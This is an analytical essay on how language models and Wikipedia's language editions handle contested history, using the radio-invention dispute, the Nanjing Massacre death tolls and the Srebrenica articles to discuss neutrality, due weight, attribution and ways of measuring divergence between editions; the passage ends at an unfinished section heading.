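# Neutrality on contested history when language models replace search and reference works

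## How readers get history from models, and what Wikipedia means by neutrality

Contested history covers past events on which nations, communities or scholars hold conflicting accounts. A mild example is the question of who invented the radio. Italians usually credit Guglielmo Marconi, while Russians credit Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours every year on Radio Day. For most of the past twenty-five years, someone with this question would have typed it into a search engine and quite likely ended up on Wikipedia. Many people now ask a large language model, the kind of system that generates text for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and read the paragraph or two it returns.

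A model's answer depends partly on the language of the question. For *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven widely used models in twelve languages who invented the radio. The answers mentioned Popov 85% of the time when the question was in Russian and 48% of the time when it was in any other language. Nearly every answer mentioned Marconi, whatever the language. An answer that mentioned Popov did not necessarily credit him with the invention, and nearly all the answers either named a rival or said that the credit is disputed. Still, about half the answers in languages other than Russian left out Popov, one of the two main candidates, with no sign that an answer in Russian would probably have included him.

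Readers are unlikely to fight over the history of the radio. But the same systems also answer questions about massacres, borders and famines, and someone at the company that builds the model has to decide what counts as a fair answer to those. Wikipedia is an obvious place to look for a rule, because its editors have argued about such questions in public for 25 years and the models already draw on its text.

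### How many people get answers this way

Surveys rarely single out history, so the best available measures concern information and news in general. In the nine-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. The figure was 24% in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, but that survey covered only six countries, so some of the rise may come from the change of countries.

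News is a less common use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and only 1% call AI their main source of news.

Far more people see AI-written answers at the top of search results than seek them out. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may well have read a model's account of the past this way.

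People who get news from chatbots have reason to check it. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news this way say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search. This gap overstates the difference in readers' habits, because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Roughly four in nine of those users say they regularly click through.

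People may overstate their own diligence, though. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of Google users, which found that clicks on search results fell by half when an AI summary appeared and that only 1% of users clicked a link inside the summary.

This change has reduced Wikipedia's page views. Tarkowski and Valdelli, in a paper commissioned by the Swiss Wikimedia association, report that human views fell 8% in 2025 and 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. In May 2026 Wikipedia had 12.4 billion human views, the lowest monthly total since the counts began in 2015.

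It is less clear how much of this AI caused. The most careful estimate comes from Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google turned on its AI Overviews summaries for everyone in the United States in May 2024, but had not made them a default in Germany or France by the end of that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles, before and after May, with visits to the German or French versions of the same articles. The English articles lost about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on a person who sees a summary is probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

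A 5% loss is real, but it is well short of the 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025 that a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board discusses in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. The former chair calls AI summaries the "convenient explanation" and suspects a generational change in how people look things up. Given the 2024 numbers, the two explanations could both be right.

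Visits to Wikipedia can fall without fewer people reading its text. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia on its own pages each month and that about 5 billion consume its content in some form, often through somebody else's product. The larger number is a rough guess, since the Foundation just took 90% of the world's internet users, but it seems right that a growing share of Wikipedia's audience never visits the site.

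### What drops out when the page does

Suppose the person asking about the radio had gone to Wikipedia instead. Many sentences in the article would have footnotes citing a book or an article. The "View history" tab lists every version of the page, with the date and the account behind each change, so anyone can see who added or removed a sentence about Popov, and when. The "Talk" tab opens the page where editors argue about what the article should say. A reader who thinks the article is unfair to Popov can rewrite it, complain on the talk page, or go to English Wikipedia's noticeboard for neutrality complaints. Search results offer less, but they at least show rival pages side by side, with their publishers' names.

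An answer composed by a language model shows readers very little of how it was put together. It may include links, as AI Overviews do, but these show only where some of the material came from, not which sources the system passed over or why one claim got three sentences and another got none. Readers have no earlier version to compare. Models also generate their text afresh each time, usually with some randomness, so two people who ask the same question may never see the same sentences and have no common page to argue over. A reader can object by typing that Popov invented radio first, and the model may change its answer. But the correction generally stays in that conversation, and the next person to ask gets the old answer.

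Readers who never open a Wikipedia talk page still benefit from the discussion there, because an editor who fixes a sentence fixes it for everyone who reads the article afterwards. The Wikimedia Foundation's figures of about 273,000 editors to 1.5 billion monthly readers, or 0.02%, lend some support to the idea that hardly anybody reads talk pages. Tarkowski and Valdelli argue that this open process was always part of what Wikipedia contributed, alongside the free articles, and that sending everybody through a single AI interface hides it.

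### How claims about the past get into a model

In the main stage of training, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a language model, and software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word a little better. The model has no separate table of inventors to consult. If Russian texts about the radio usually mention Popov and English texts usually mention Marconi, the numbers come to reflect both patterns, and the model follows the Russian pattern when asked in Russian.

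Guey and colleagues think this may be enough to explain the radio result, though they had no access to training data and could not confirm it. They tested the simplest version of the explanation, that a model is trained on more Russian text about Popov, by using the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language to estimate the amount of text. Article length accounted for very little of the effect. But it is a crude measure of how much a country writes about its heroes, so the question remains open.

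Languages supply very unequal amounts of text, as Wikipedia illustrates. It has editions in 342 languages, each written separately by its own editors under its own rules. Yet English has drawn 49% of all page views since 2015, according to the Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, while Hindi, the world's third most spoken language, ranks 25th. Article counts can be misleading. The edition with the second-largest number of articles is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, because a bot wrote many of them.

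Text quality is also a concern for small languages. Wikipedia is often the only structured source developers can find in these languages, and Tarkowski and Valdelli cite an estimate by editors of four African-language editions that 40–60% of the articles are uncorrected machine translations. A model trained on those articles is learning partly from the output of another machine.

After this stage a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on comparisons in which people, or other models following written guidelines, choose the better of two replies, which makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. This later training probably adds few facts about the 1890s, but it shapes whether the model names one inventor flatly, lists the rivals, or says that historians disagree. If the people choosing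 happen to like short, confident replies, the model could leave out Popov simply because of that preference in style.

Many products also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents, usually through a web search, before they answer. Software turns the question into search terms, finds pages and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer. Retrieval can supply facts that training missed, and it gives the product sources to link to. It won't necessarily even out the differences between languages, since a search in Russian will tend to return Russian pages.

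Language models draw on Wikipedia both in training and when they search the web. AI companies have used it as training text since at least 2019, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that it is among the sources AI summaries cite most often. A slant in one language edition can therefore reach the same reader by both routes. Checking a chatbot's answer against Wikipedia is also a weaker test than it looks, since the two may agree only because the answer came from the article.

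### What Wikipedia means by a neutral point of view

Wikipedia's rule for disputed subjects is the neutral point of view, or NPOV. Under the English edition's policy, editors must cover every significant view found in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Wikimedia Foundation staff, counts 126 language editions with such a policy page, well under half of all editions.

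Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV), editors are meant to summarize the sources impartially, so if the sources are damning, a neutral article will be damning too. The word "neutral" misleads people about this. The policy also uses a few terms that have particular meanings on Wikipedia.

A reliable source is one that editors can trust to get its facts right on the point in question, even if it isn't impartial. Johnson and colleagues note that a government source may present only the official view and still be excellent evidence of what that view is. By the same reasoning, a Russian state museum would be a good source for the fact that Russia honours Popov, but a poor one, on its own, for the claim that he came first. Wikipedia has no fixed list of approved sources. Editors judge case by case, although the English edition keeps a summary of how past arguments about the most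 disputed sources ended.

Due weight is the part of NPOV that gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, rather than equal space. In Johnson and colleagues' example, the belief that the Earth is flat should get no prominence in the article about the Earth, but it can have its own article because it has a long history.

Attribution means saying who holds a claim instead of stating it as fact. For example, "Russians credit Popov with inventing the radio" attributes the claim, while "Popov invented the radio" states it in the encyclopedia's own voice. Editors usually watch for opinions presented as facts, but Johnson and colleagues point out that presenting a fact as an opinion is also a kind of bias, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." In history this can do real damage, because adding "according to survivors" to an account of a killing that the archives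 document thoroughly makes it sound like one side's allegation.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires editors to describe a controversy without resolving it or seeking a middle position. An article that declared Popov and Marconi joint inventors of radio as a compromise would break the rule unless reliable sources had reached that conclusion, because the compromise would be the editors' own verdict.

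None of this happens automatically when a developer trains a model. Under due weight, editors follow what reliable sources say, whereas a model trained on raw text is shaped by whatever is common in it, so a claim copied across a thousand websites may influence the model more than a careful monograph. Developers do filter their data, but removing junk is much cruder than deciding how much space Popov deserves.

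Wikipedia has a version of this problem too, apart from how editors behave in bitter disputes. Johnson and colleagues note that some language communities have plenty of open research and news in their own language, while others have very little. Each community also interprets and enforces NPOV for itself. So the Russian and Italian editions could both follow the rule in good faith and still give Popov very different amounts of space.

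## Sorting a historical dispute into separate claims

Attribution and due weight apply to single claims, but people tend to argue about whole events. In the Nanjing Massacre, Japanese troops killed Chinese prisoners and civilians after capturing the city, then China's capital, in December 1937. Asking whether the massacre is disputed is unhelpful because historians agree that it happened but disagree about how many people died. A model that treats the whole event as disputed will hedge about the killing itself, while one that treats it all as settled will probably give a death toll as though it were known exactly.

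### Writing out the claims

Sorting a dispute starts with listing the claims in one account from each side, one claim to a sentence. The next step is to pair the claims that seem to conflict and check that they really do. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, had a language model extract and pair claims from Wikipedia articles on a night in 1462 when Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia, attacked the Ottoman sultan's camp. One of their pairs sets a Romanian claim that the attack was a victory against a Turkish claim that it was a failed assassination. Both could be true, because Vlad could have missed the sultan and still badly hurt the army. Vlad's aim is a question of fact, though a hard one to answer now, while calling the result a "victory" is a judgement.

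The next step is to identify what evidence would settle each conflict that survives this check. Sometimes existing documents already settle it. Sometimes a document could settle it, but nobody has found one. And sometimes no document could, because the parties agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. Most claims then fall into one of five kinds.

### Five kinds of claim

Some claims are well-documented facts that somebody denies. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated nearby villages, while Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. Records from people with no reason to agree settle a claim like this, and the best records come from the side they embarrass. A model should state the claim as fact. If the denial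 matters, the model should include it as a fact about the deniers, in this case that the Soviet government hid the explosion.

A death toll is usually a factual question on which the evidence is incomplete. New records could narrow the range, though in many cases they never will. An answer should give a range and specify who counted, over what area and between which dates. Creanga and colleagues imagine one source with 15,000 casualties and another with 1,500, and point out that a model that averages them (8,250) represents neither source accurately. Listing every figure isn't much better, since one may rest on a survey and another on a guess.

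Claims about cause, blame or a legal label are interpretations. Documents limit which interpretations are reasonable, but two people can accept every document and still disagree about how much a commander's negligence contributed to the outcome. A model needs to attribute these claims to a named historian, court or school of thought, because readers can't check a phrase like "critics say". It can state as fact that a court convicted a general, but it should treat any claim about whether the conviction was right as an interpretation.

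Evidence can show which name for an event is most common in each language, but somebody still has to choose which one to use. It is sensible to adopt a naming rule, state it and apply it everywhere, because without one the choice tends to follow the most recent complaint. One workable rule is to use the most common name in current scholarship in the language of the answer, and to give the main alternatives once.

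Disputes over credit and priority are easier to sort out than they look. In the radio case, Popov showed a receiver to a scientific society in St Petersburg in May 1895, and Marconi applied for a British patent in June 1896. Dated papers, patents and demonstrations establish who did what first, so an answer can state those steps without attribution. Claims about who invented the radio do need attribution, because they depend on which step counts as the invention, and the records don't settle that.

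### Telling revision from denial

Historians revise accepted accounts all the time, so before calling something a denied fact, one has to know that the people rejecting it aren't simply doing that work. The word "revisionism" doesn't make the distinction clear, because many writers use it for the dishonest version. Ortu and colleagues define it as reinterpreting or altering historical facts to serve political, ideological or cultural agendas, which is close to what "denial" means here. Motives are hard to see, so it is easier to look at who publishes a claim, in how many countries scholars support it, whether its supporters address the documentary evidence, and whether historians on both sides share a core of facts.

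Japan's argument over Nanjing includes both revision and denial. *The Nanjing Incident* (Askew, 2002) describes three schools, named for their views of the death toll. The Great Massacre School puts the toll at well over 100,000, the Middle-of-the-Road School at roughly 13,000 to 42,000, and the Illusion School at a few thousand at most, or none.

In 1997 a Japanese publisher released the diary of John Rabe, the German who had chaired the committee running a safety zone for civilians in Nanjing. Rabe estimated that 50,000 to 60,000 people had died, including soldiers killed in the fighting. Several members of the Great Massacre School then lowered their estimates from 200,000 to somewhat over 100,000, and Askew thinks the diary prompted this revision.

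The Illusion School denounced the same diary, which describes looting, rape and the execution of thousands of men. Askew reports that the school consists mainly of conservative writers who are not professional historians and that it publishes through small conservative presses and magazines. He knew of no academic supporters in English or Chinese. His account calls for some caution because he belongs to the rival Middle-of-the-Road School and was writing in 2002.

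But Kasahara, a member of the Great Massacre School, describes the deniers in much the same way. In *Reconciling Narratives of the Nanjing Massacre in Japanese and Chinese Textbooks*, Kasahara writes that Japan's historical profession and Supreme Court have treated the massacre as fact, and that the Foreign Ministry says the killing of many noncombatants "cannot be denied". Kasahara traces the continuing public doubt largely to groups of politicians and activists. For example, HNN's *Japanese leaders dispute 'Rape of Nanking' death toll* reports that about 100 ruling-party lawmakers announced, after a month's review, that the toll was about 20,000.

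Counting the countries whose historians agree on a claim works only where those historians can speak freely. According to Askew, much of the Chinese scholarship repeats the government's line. When Kaz Ross of the University of Tasmania interviewed researchers in Nanjing anonymously in 2006, they favoured death tolls between 40,000 and 150,000 but feared for their careers if they said so. A state can sustain false certainty as well as false doubt, so agreement among Chinese publications on 300,000 is weak evidence for that number. Agreement among Chinese, Japanese, American and German witnesses that a massacre took place is much stronger evidence, because no single government controlled them all.

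The best evidence of a shared core comes from a joint history project that the two governments began in 2006, with ten historians on each side. According to the preface of the project's first-phase report, *第１期「日中歴史共同研究」報告書*, each paper gives its author's own views, but the discussion started from a basic agreement about responsibility for the war. Both sides called the war an act of Japanese aggression, according to AFP's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide*.

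Zhang Lianhong, who drafted the Chinese text on Nanjing, describes the negotiations in *学術対話* ("Academic Dialogue"), which reprints both final versions. The Japanese author, Shoji Junichiro, worked for the Defence Ministry's research institute, which gave him strong institutional reasons to play down the troops' conduct. He nevertheless wrote that Japanese troops massacred prisoners, fleeing soldiers and some civilians, and that rape, looting and arson were frequent.

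### The Nanjing Massacre, claim by claim

It is easier to establish that the Nanjing Massacre happened than how many people died. The International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE) gave two figures in its judgment on Japan's wartime leaders. *Conventional War Crimes (Atrocities)* puts the number of murdered civilians and prisoners at over 200,000, but *Verdicts*, two chapters later, says "upwards of 100,000" in convicting the Japanese commander, Matsui Iwane. A Chinese tribunal in Nanjing had found over 300,000 in 1947. Yang (1990) notes in *A Sino-Japanese Controversy* that the two tribunals agreed on about 20,000 rapes and on damage to a third of the buildings.

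The IMTFE defended its higher figure by citing more than 155,000 burials. One charity, the Chongshantang, reported 112,266 of them, but many historians now think its records were exaggerated or invented. Without them, the count falls to about 43,000. Burial records also include soldiers who died fighting and omit victims whose bodies troops burned or threw into the Yangtze, so they can overstate or understate the number of people massacred.

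Other evidence has its own flaws. In the spring of 1938 the American sociologist Lewis Smythe surveyed every fiftieth inhabited house in Nanking, which left out families with no survivors. Japanese units recorded killing prisoners but often inflated the numbers, though these records do come from the side that did the killing. The historian Bob Tadashi Wakabayashi, editor of *The Nanking Atrocity, 1937–38*, concludes that the military records alone prove at least 29,240 unlawful killings, and more likely 46,215.

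Historians also count different things. Hata Ikuhiko, of the Middle-of-the-Road School, counts civilians and disarmed prisoners in and just outside the city. Kasahara adds six surrounding counties, a longer period, and fleeing soldiers whom the Japanese shot. Itakura Yoshiaki leaves out soldiers caught in civilian clothes.

| Who | Toll | Area | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing tribunal, 1947; China's official figure | over 300,000 | Nanjing | six weeks, in Chinese textbooks |
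| IMTFE, main finding | over 200,000 | Nanjing and vicinity | first six weeks |
| IMTFE, verdict on Matsui | upwards of 100,000 | Nanjing | six or seven weeks |
| Kasahara, as reported by Askew | over 100,000, perhaps nearly 200,000 or more | city and six counties | 4 December to March |
| Wakabayashi | well over 100,000, under 200,000 | city and six counties | early December to end of March |
| Hata | 38,000–42,000 | city and outskirts | 13 December to early February |
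| Itakura | 13,000–19,000 | city and outskirts | 13 December to early February |

Askew suspects that Hata and Kasahara would agree if they used the same definitions. I doubt definitions explain the whole gap. Elsewhere Kasahara has given a narrower estimate of 160,000 to 170,000, of which the rural counties account for only about 30,000. The two also disagree about a matter of fact, the size of the Chinese garrison, which Kasahara puts at 150,000 and Hata at 100,000.

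Wakabayashi considers any figure from just over 40,000 to just under 200,000 defensible, and that is a reasonable range to give. An answer should still mention China's official figure of 300,000, because readers will come across it.

On responsibility, the IMTFE convicted Matsui for failing to control the troops and the foreign minister, Hirota Koki, for failing to press the cabinet to stop them. It cleared a staff officer, Muto Akira, over Nanjing because it found that a subordinate could not have intervened. The causes remain in dispute. The Japanese text in the joint report blames missing rules on prisoners, too few military police and an advance that outran its supplies. It lists the Chinese command's failures as a secondary reason why so many died. Zhang recalls that the two sides argued fiercely over this at two meetings. The Chinese historians held that all the responsibility was Japan's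 because there would have been no massacre without the invasion, but the Japanese side kept the passage.

The historians also disagreed about the name. Chinese writers use *Nanjing datusha*, "Nanjing great massacre". Shoji's draft had "Nanjing Incident" in its heading. The Chinese historians objected that this diluted the event, and the final version has "Nanjing massacre incident". English has "Nanjing Massacre", "Rape of Nanking" and several others, and Askew (2004) says in *New Research on the Nanjing Incident* that researchers have yet to agree on a neutral name. Using "Incident" does not show that a writer is a denier, since Kasahara used it in the title of a 1997 book. But the IMTFE found that Japan had called the entire war in China an "Incident" and used this as an excuse to ignore the laws of war, which may be why people object to the word.

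| Claim | Kind | Form of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese troops massacred prisoners and civilians, and committed widespread rape, looting and arson | documented fact that some deny | plain assertion |
| How many people they killed | incomplete evidence | range, with area, period and who counts as a victim |
| Matsui and Hirota were convicted over the atrocities | documented fact | plain assertion, naming the tribunal |
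| Chinese command failures made the toll worse | interpretation | attribution to the Japanese authors, with the Chinese objection |
| Killing prisoners was policy throughout the army | interpretation | plain assertion of the orders that survive, attribution of the wider claim |
| "Massacre", "Incident" or "Rape" | naming | stated rule, with the alternatives given once |

Credit and priority do not come into this case.

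### Two ways to get it wrong

A common error is to treat a fact that some people deny as an open question. Kasahara quotes a footnote from a Japanese textbook written by a nationalist group. The group concedes that the Japanese army killed and wounded many Chinese, then adds that there are "various views" about the historical facts, including the casualty estimate, and that debate continues. The toll is still debated, but extending that debate to "the historical facts" leaves students free to doubt the rest.

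A model can make the same mistake by following a rule that works well elsewhere. Creanga and colleagues told a model to preserve the conflict between its sources and never resolve it, and a model judge gave the resulting summaries of Vlad's night attack a perfect score for neutrality. They had defined neutrality as attributing each side's claims without endorsing any, so the score mostly shows that the model followed the instruction. This does little harm when the subject is a medieval raid, but the same instruction applied to Nanjing would present the Illusion School as equal to the historians. The tests for false balance described later are meant to catch this failure.

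The opposite error is to treat an open interpretation as settled. The Chinese text in the joint report says there is no doubt that the Japanese army, from top to bottom, carried out a policy of killing prisoners. Its footnote cites evidence of orders to kill prisoners in three units. The Japanese historians replied that there was no uniform policy and that some units released their prisoners. Evidence from three units is enough to show that some commanders ordered massacres, but not to establish the policy of the whole army.

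Figures can also become fixed in this way. After the Japanese side questioned the burial records, Zhang removed or toned down the references to them, explaining that 3,000 characters left no room for the argument, but the total of 300,000 stayed in.

### When the sorting is itself in dispute

A low enough death toll becomes a form of denial, but historians disagree about where that happens. Wakabayashi thinks figures under 40,000 are hard to reconcile with the evidence, while Askew treats Itakura's 13,000 as serious scholarship. We can't identify denial from the number alone, since the military historian Hara Takeshi arrived at about 20,000, the same figure as the lawmakers, and Askew counts him among the scholars. The
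 difference is whether the person shows how they reached the figure and would change it if the records required.

A legal argument can also have the same effect as denial. In a 2001 survey of Japanese researchers and writers on Nanjing, every respondent from the Great Massacre School said it was illegal to execute soldiers who had changed into civilian clothes, and almost everyone else said it was legal. Anyone who accepts the second view can exclude thousands of deaths from the massacre without disputing that they happened. The remedy is to describe the act before labeling it: Japanese troops rounded up men they took for soldiers and killed them. The legal argument can follow, with each view attributed to the people who hold it.

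"Genocide" is harder still, because the word has legal, scholarly and political uses. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The International Court of Justice applied that definition in 2007 and ruled that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, but that the evidence did not establish the required intent for the mass killings elsewhere in Bosnia. Some scholars use broader definitions that include political groups or social classes. Parliaments also vote on the label, often with present-day alliances in mind. "It was genocide" may therefore refer to a court judgment, a scholarly conclusion or a parliamentary vote, and an answer has to make clear which. The argument over English Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide, discussed later, is partly about this distinction.

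Turkey's government accepts that many Armenians died during the deportations that began in 1915 but rejects the word "genocide", which most scholars of the subject use. No international court has tried the case, so the label is legally unresolved, although scholarly opinion is close to settled. Ortu and colleagues mention Turkey as a familiar case of genocide denial, but their classification carries little authority by itself because they assembled their dataset of 500 disputed events without direct help from professional historians. Giving the two positions equal standing would misstate the scholarship. An answer can instead state plainly that the deportations and mass killings happened, say that most genocide scholars call them genocide, and attribute the rejection of that word to the Turkish government.

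## Measuring how Wikipedia's language editions diverge

The next step after sorting a dispute into claims is to find out how existing accounts treat each claim. Wikipedia's language editions are convenient for this because they cover the same events, keep every past version and supply text to language models.

Editors of a Wikipedia language edition have to settle their disagreements with each other, but not with editors of other editions. In *Exploring linguistic points of view of Wikipedia*, Massa and Scrinzi (2011) asked whether each edition therefore develops its own point of view. They built a website, Manypedia, for comparing machine translations of different editions' articles. The site is no longer online, but readers can make much the same comparison with two browser windows and a translation tool.

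Comparing two language editions' articles on the same subject will nearly always turn up differences. It is harder to tell how large the differences are, whether they are unusual for that pair of editions, and what caused them. Researchers have counted topics, years, edit wars, citations and individual facts, but each of these measures is incomplete.

### Topics, periods and edit wars

The broadest measure of divergence is which subjects each edition covers. According to Creanga and colleagues, Hecht and Gergle (2009) were the first to quantify what they called self-focus bias, the tendency of each edition to give disproportionate coverage to topics from its own part of the world. Miquel-Ribé and Laniado extended the work to 40 languages in 2018 and found that editions share much less than one might expect.

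Self-focus is weak evidence of bias in any single article. Romanian Wikipedia could have a long article on every medieval Wallachian battle and describe each of them fairly. But coverage can slant a whole subject. Johnson and colleagues point out that a collection of balanced articles is itself unbalanced if it covers the notable misdeeds of only one side in a conflict.

A narrower measure is which periods of history get the most attention. Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2017), in *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions*, started with the English articles on the histories of the 193 UN member states. They added the matching articles in 29 other editions and every article that these pages linked to, about 773,000 in all. They then collected every four-digit number from 1000 to 2016 and treated it as a year, which gave about 17 million dates. A check of 3,300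 of these numbers found few mistakes, except in the eleventh century, where about a quarter weren't years because the number 1000 has many other uses.

For each country, Samoilenko and colleagues worked out what share of an edition's dates fell in each year. They then compared the editions two at a time with a standard formula, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$J(p \parallel q) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t p(t)\log_2\frac{2p(t)}{p(t)+q(t)} + \sum_t q(t)\log_2\frac{2q(t)}{p(t)+q(t)}\right]$$

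Here p(t) is the share of the first edition's dates that fall in year t, and q(t) is the same share for the second edition. The result is 0 if the two editions have the same share of dates in every year and 1 if they have no year in common.

Suppose two articles on Nanjing mention only 1937, when the massacre began, and 1946, when the Tokyo trial opened. The first mentions 1937 thirty times and 1946 ten times, and the second does the reverse. For 1937, p is 0.75 and q is 0.25, so the fraction in the first sum is 2 × 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25) = 1.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.585. For 1946, the fraction is 0.5 and its logarithm is −1. The first sum is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.189. The second sum is the same because the articles mirror each other, so the divergence is also 0.189. If the second article instead mentioned the two years equally often, the divergence would be 0.049.

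Samoilenko and colleagues found mostly low divergence between editions. The median over all pairs of editions ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 depending on the country, though some pairs were much further apart. Belgium's timeline was almost identical in all 30 editions, while China's was among the most varied, partly because the Russian edition gave less space to the 1960s to 1980s, when the Soviet Union and China had fallen out. Year counts can't show whether Russian editors were avoiding the subject or just hadn't written much about it.

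Counts of year mentions also can't show what an article says about a year. An article that describes the Nanjing Massacre and one that denies it could mention 1937 equally often and have a divergence of 0. The study also left out Chinese, Arabic and Persian, whose calendars and numerals would have needed separate software, so it doesn't compare Chinese accounts with Japanese ones.

The formula also suits large collections better than single articles. Samoilenko and colleagues had at least 394 articles for every country, but a single article may contain only a few dozen dates, so few that chance alone can produce a sizeable divergence. A simple check is to split one article's dates at random into two halves and compare them. If the halves diverge about as much as the two editions do, chance could explain the difference between the editions.

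In *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2014) measured edit wars by finding pairs of editors who had each undone the other's work on an article. They scored each pair by the edit count of its less active member, so a fight between two regulars counts for more than one between a regular and a newcomer. They dropped the highest-scoring pair, in case it was a personal feud, added up the remaining scores and multiplied the sum by the number of people who had edited the article. For example, an article with 50 editors and three such pairs, scoring 40, 12 and 5, gets (12 + 5) × 50 = 850.

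Editors of different language editions mostly fight over different articles. Yasseri and colleagues listed the 100 most contested articles in each of ten editions as of March 2010. Only "Jesus" and "Homeopathy" were on all four of the English, German, French and Spanish lists, and 67 of the English entries were on none of the other three. In smaller editions, such as the Czech and Hebrew ones, editors fought largely over articles about local places. History and historical figures made up 9% of entries, although the study probably classified some disputes about the past under politics, countries or religion.

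An edit war needs people on both sides, so an article can score low because its editors all hold the same view or because the dissenters have left. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the article is poor. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which groups of editors with mixed political views had more constructive debates and produced better articles.

### Titles and facts: the Srebrenica articles

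In *Neutral or National Point of View?*, Rogers and Sendijarevic (2012) read and compared Wikipedia's articles on the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces took a town that Dutch UN troops were supposed to protect and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The articles came from six editions: English, Dutch, Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian. People who speak one of the last four languages can generally understand the others, so language can hardly have kept the editors of those editions from each other's sources.

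The comparison covered titles, templates (standard boxes such as warning notices), tables of contents, selected details, images, references, talk pages, and the editors' names and locations. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), reviewing a later version of the study, published in a book by Rogers, adds that the selected details included the number of victims. The book also looked at when each article began and which editors worked on several editions.

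Wikipedia's language editions differed even in the titles of their articles on the killings at Srebrenica. *Wissenschaftliche Einordnung des Neutral Point of View*, a German book chapter on research into Wikipedia's neutrality rule, lists the titles as of 20 December 2010. The English, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian editions used "Srebrenica massacre", the Bosnian and Croatian editions used "Srebrenica genocide", and the Dutch edition used "Fall of Srebrenica", which leaves out the killings.

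Rogers and Sendijarevic concluded that the articles expressed national points of view more than a neutral one. They traced the Bosnian, Dutch and Serbian viewpoints to particular groups of editors and their references. The Bosnian article had "featured" status, a mark of quality, and anonymous users couldn't edit it. The Serbian article opened with notices warning that it was inaccurate and not neutral. These labels are not a reliable way to compare the two articles, because editors who agree with one another can feature a slanted article, and editors who are still arguing may put a warning on a better one.

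The English article was part of the dispute. Editors from the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions kept trying to get their versions into it, and several received temporary blocks. People on the Serbian side often called it "western". Because editors worked across editions, the six articles weren't independent accounts. If two editions agree on a detail, the same person may have written both passages.

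The Serbo-Croatian edition had reopened in 2005 after one editor promised that it would be "absolutely NPOV, liberal and anti-nationalist". Its article tried to combine the Bosnian and Serbian points of view, and according to the German chapter, Rogers and Sendijarevic thought it had succeeded in mediating between them. The Signpost calls the result "much softened" and notes that it had very few editors. The result may not be neutral, because disputes are easier to avoid with so few editors and Wikipedia's neutrality rule does not require a midpoint between two national accounts.

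The Dutch article was also very short. In *Srebrenica and the Dutch Wikipedia*, van der Kruk (2011), a student in Amsterdam, checked whether that was unusual by comparing its length with the English article's, then doing the same for three other genocides.

| Article, December 2010 | English words | Dutch words | Dutch as share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian genocide | 14,577 | 4,252 | 29% |
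| The Holocaust | 22,943 | 4,603 | 20% |
| Rwandan genocide | 8,419 | 2,462 | 29% |
| Srebrenica massacre | 22,698 | 1,918 | 8% |

Van der Kruk treats the 8% as a reason to investigate what looks like a Dutch blind spot. But the figure also depends on the length of the English article on Srebrenica, which was nearly as long as the one on the Holocaust, perhaps because so many people were arguing over it. If it had been as long as the English article on Rwanda, the Dutch share would have been 23%, which is unremarkable. Better evidence of a blind spot is that the Dutch article was the shortest of the four in absolute terms, although Dutch soldiers had been at Srebrenica. Van der Kruk also made a word cloud of the Dutch article, in which military terms were prominent and the Dutch word for "massacre" did not appear.

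Comparing facts by hand requires readers of every language involved, so people have begun to automate it. Usually, a language model splits each article into single statements and checks whether each one is present, missing or contradicted in the other article. Johnson and colleagues think judging the balance of a whole article requires something like this, because simpler tools examine tone and can't detect what an article leaves out.

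These methods also need checking. Creanga and colleagues used a model to extract and pair claims about Vlad's night attack, but the people they employed checked a different part of the study. Software can mark a fact as missing when editors have moved it to a separate article. A model that learned the fact from Wikipedia in training might also mark it as present when the article only hints at it. Bilingual readers should therefore check samples of both the "missing" verdicts and the matches.

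### Citations and change over time: three events in Romanian history

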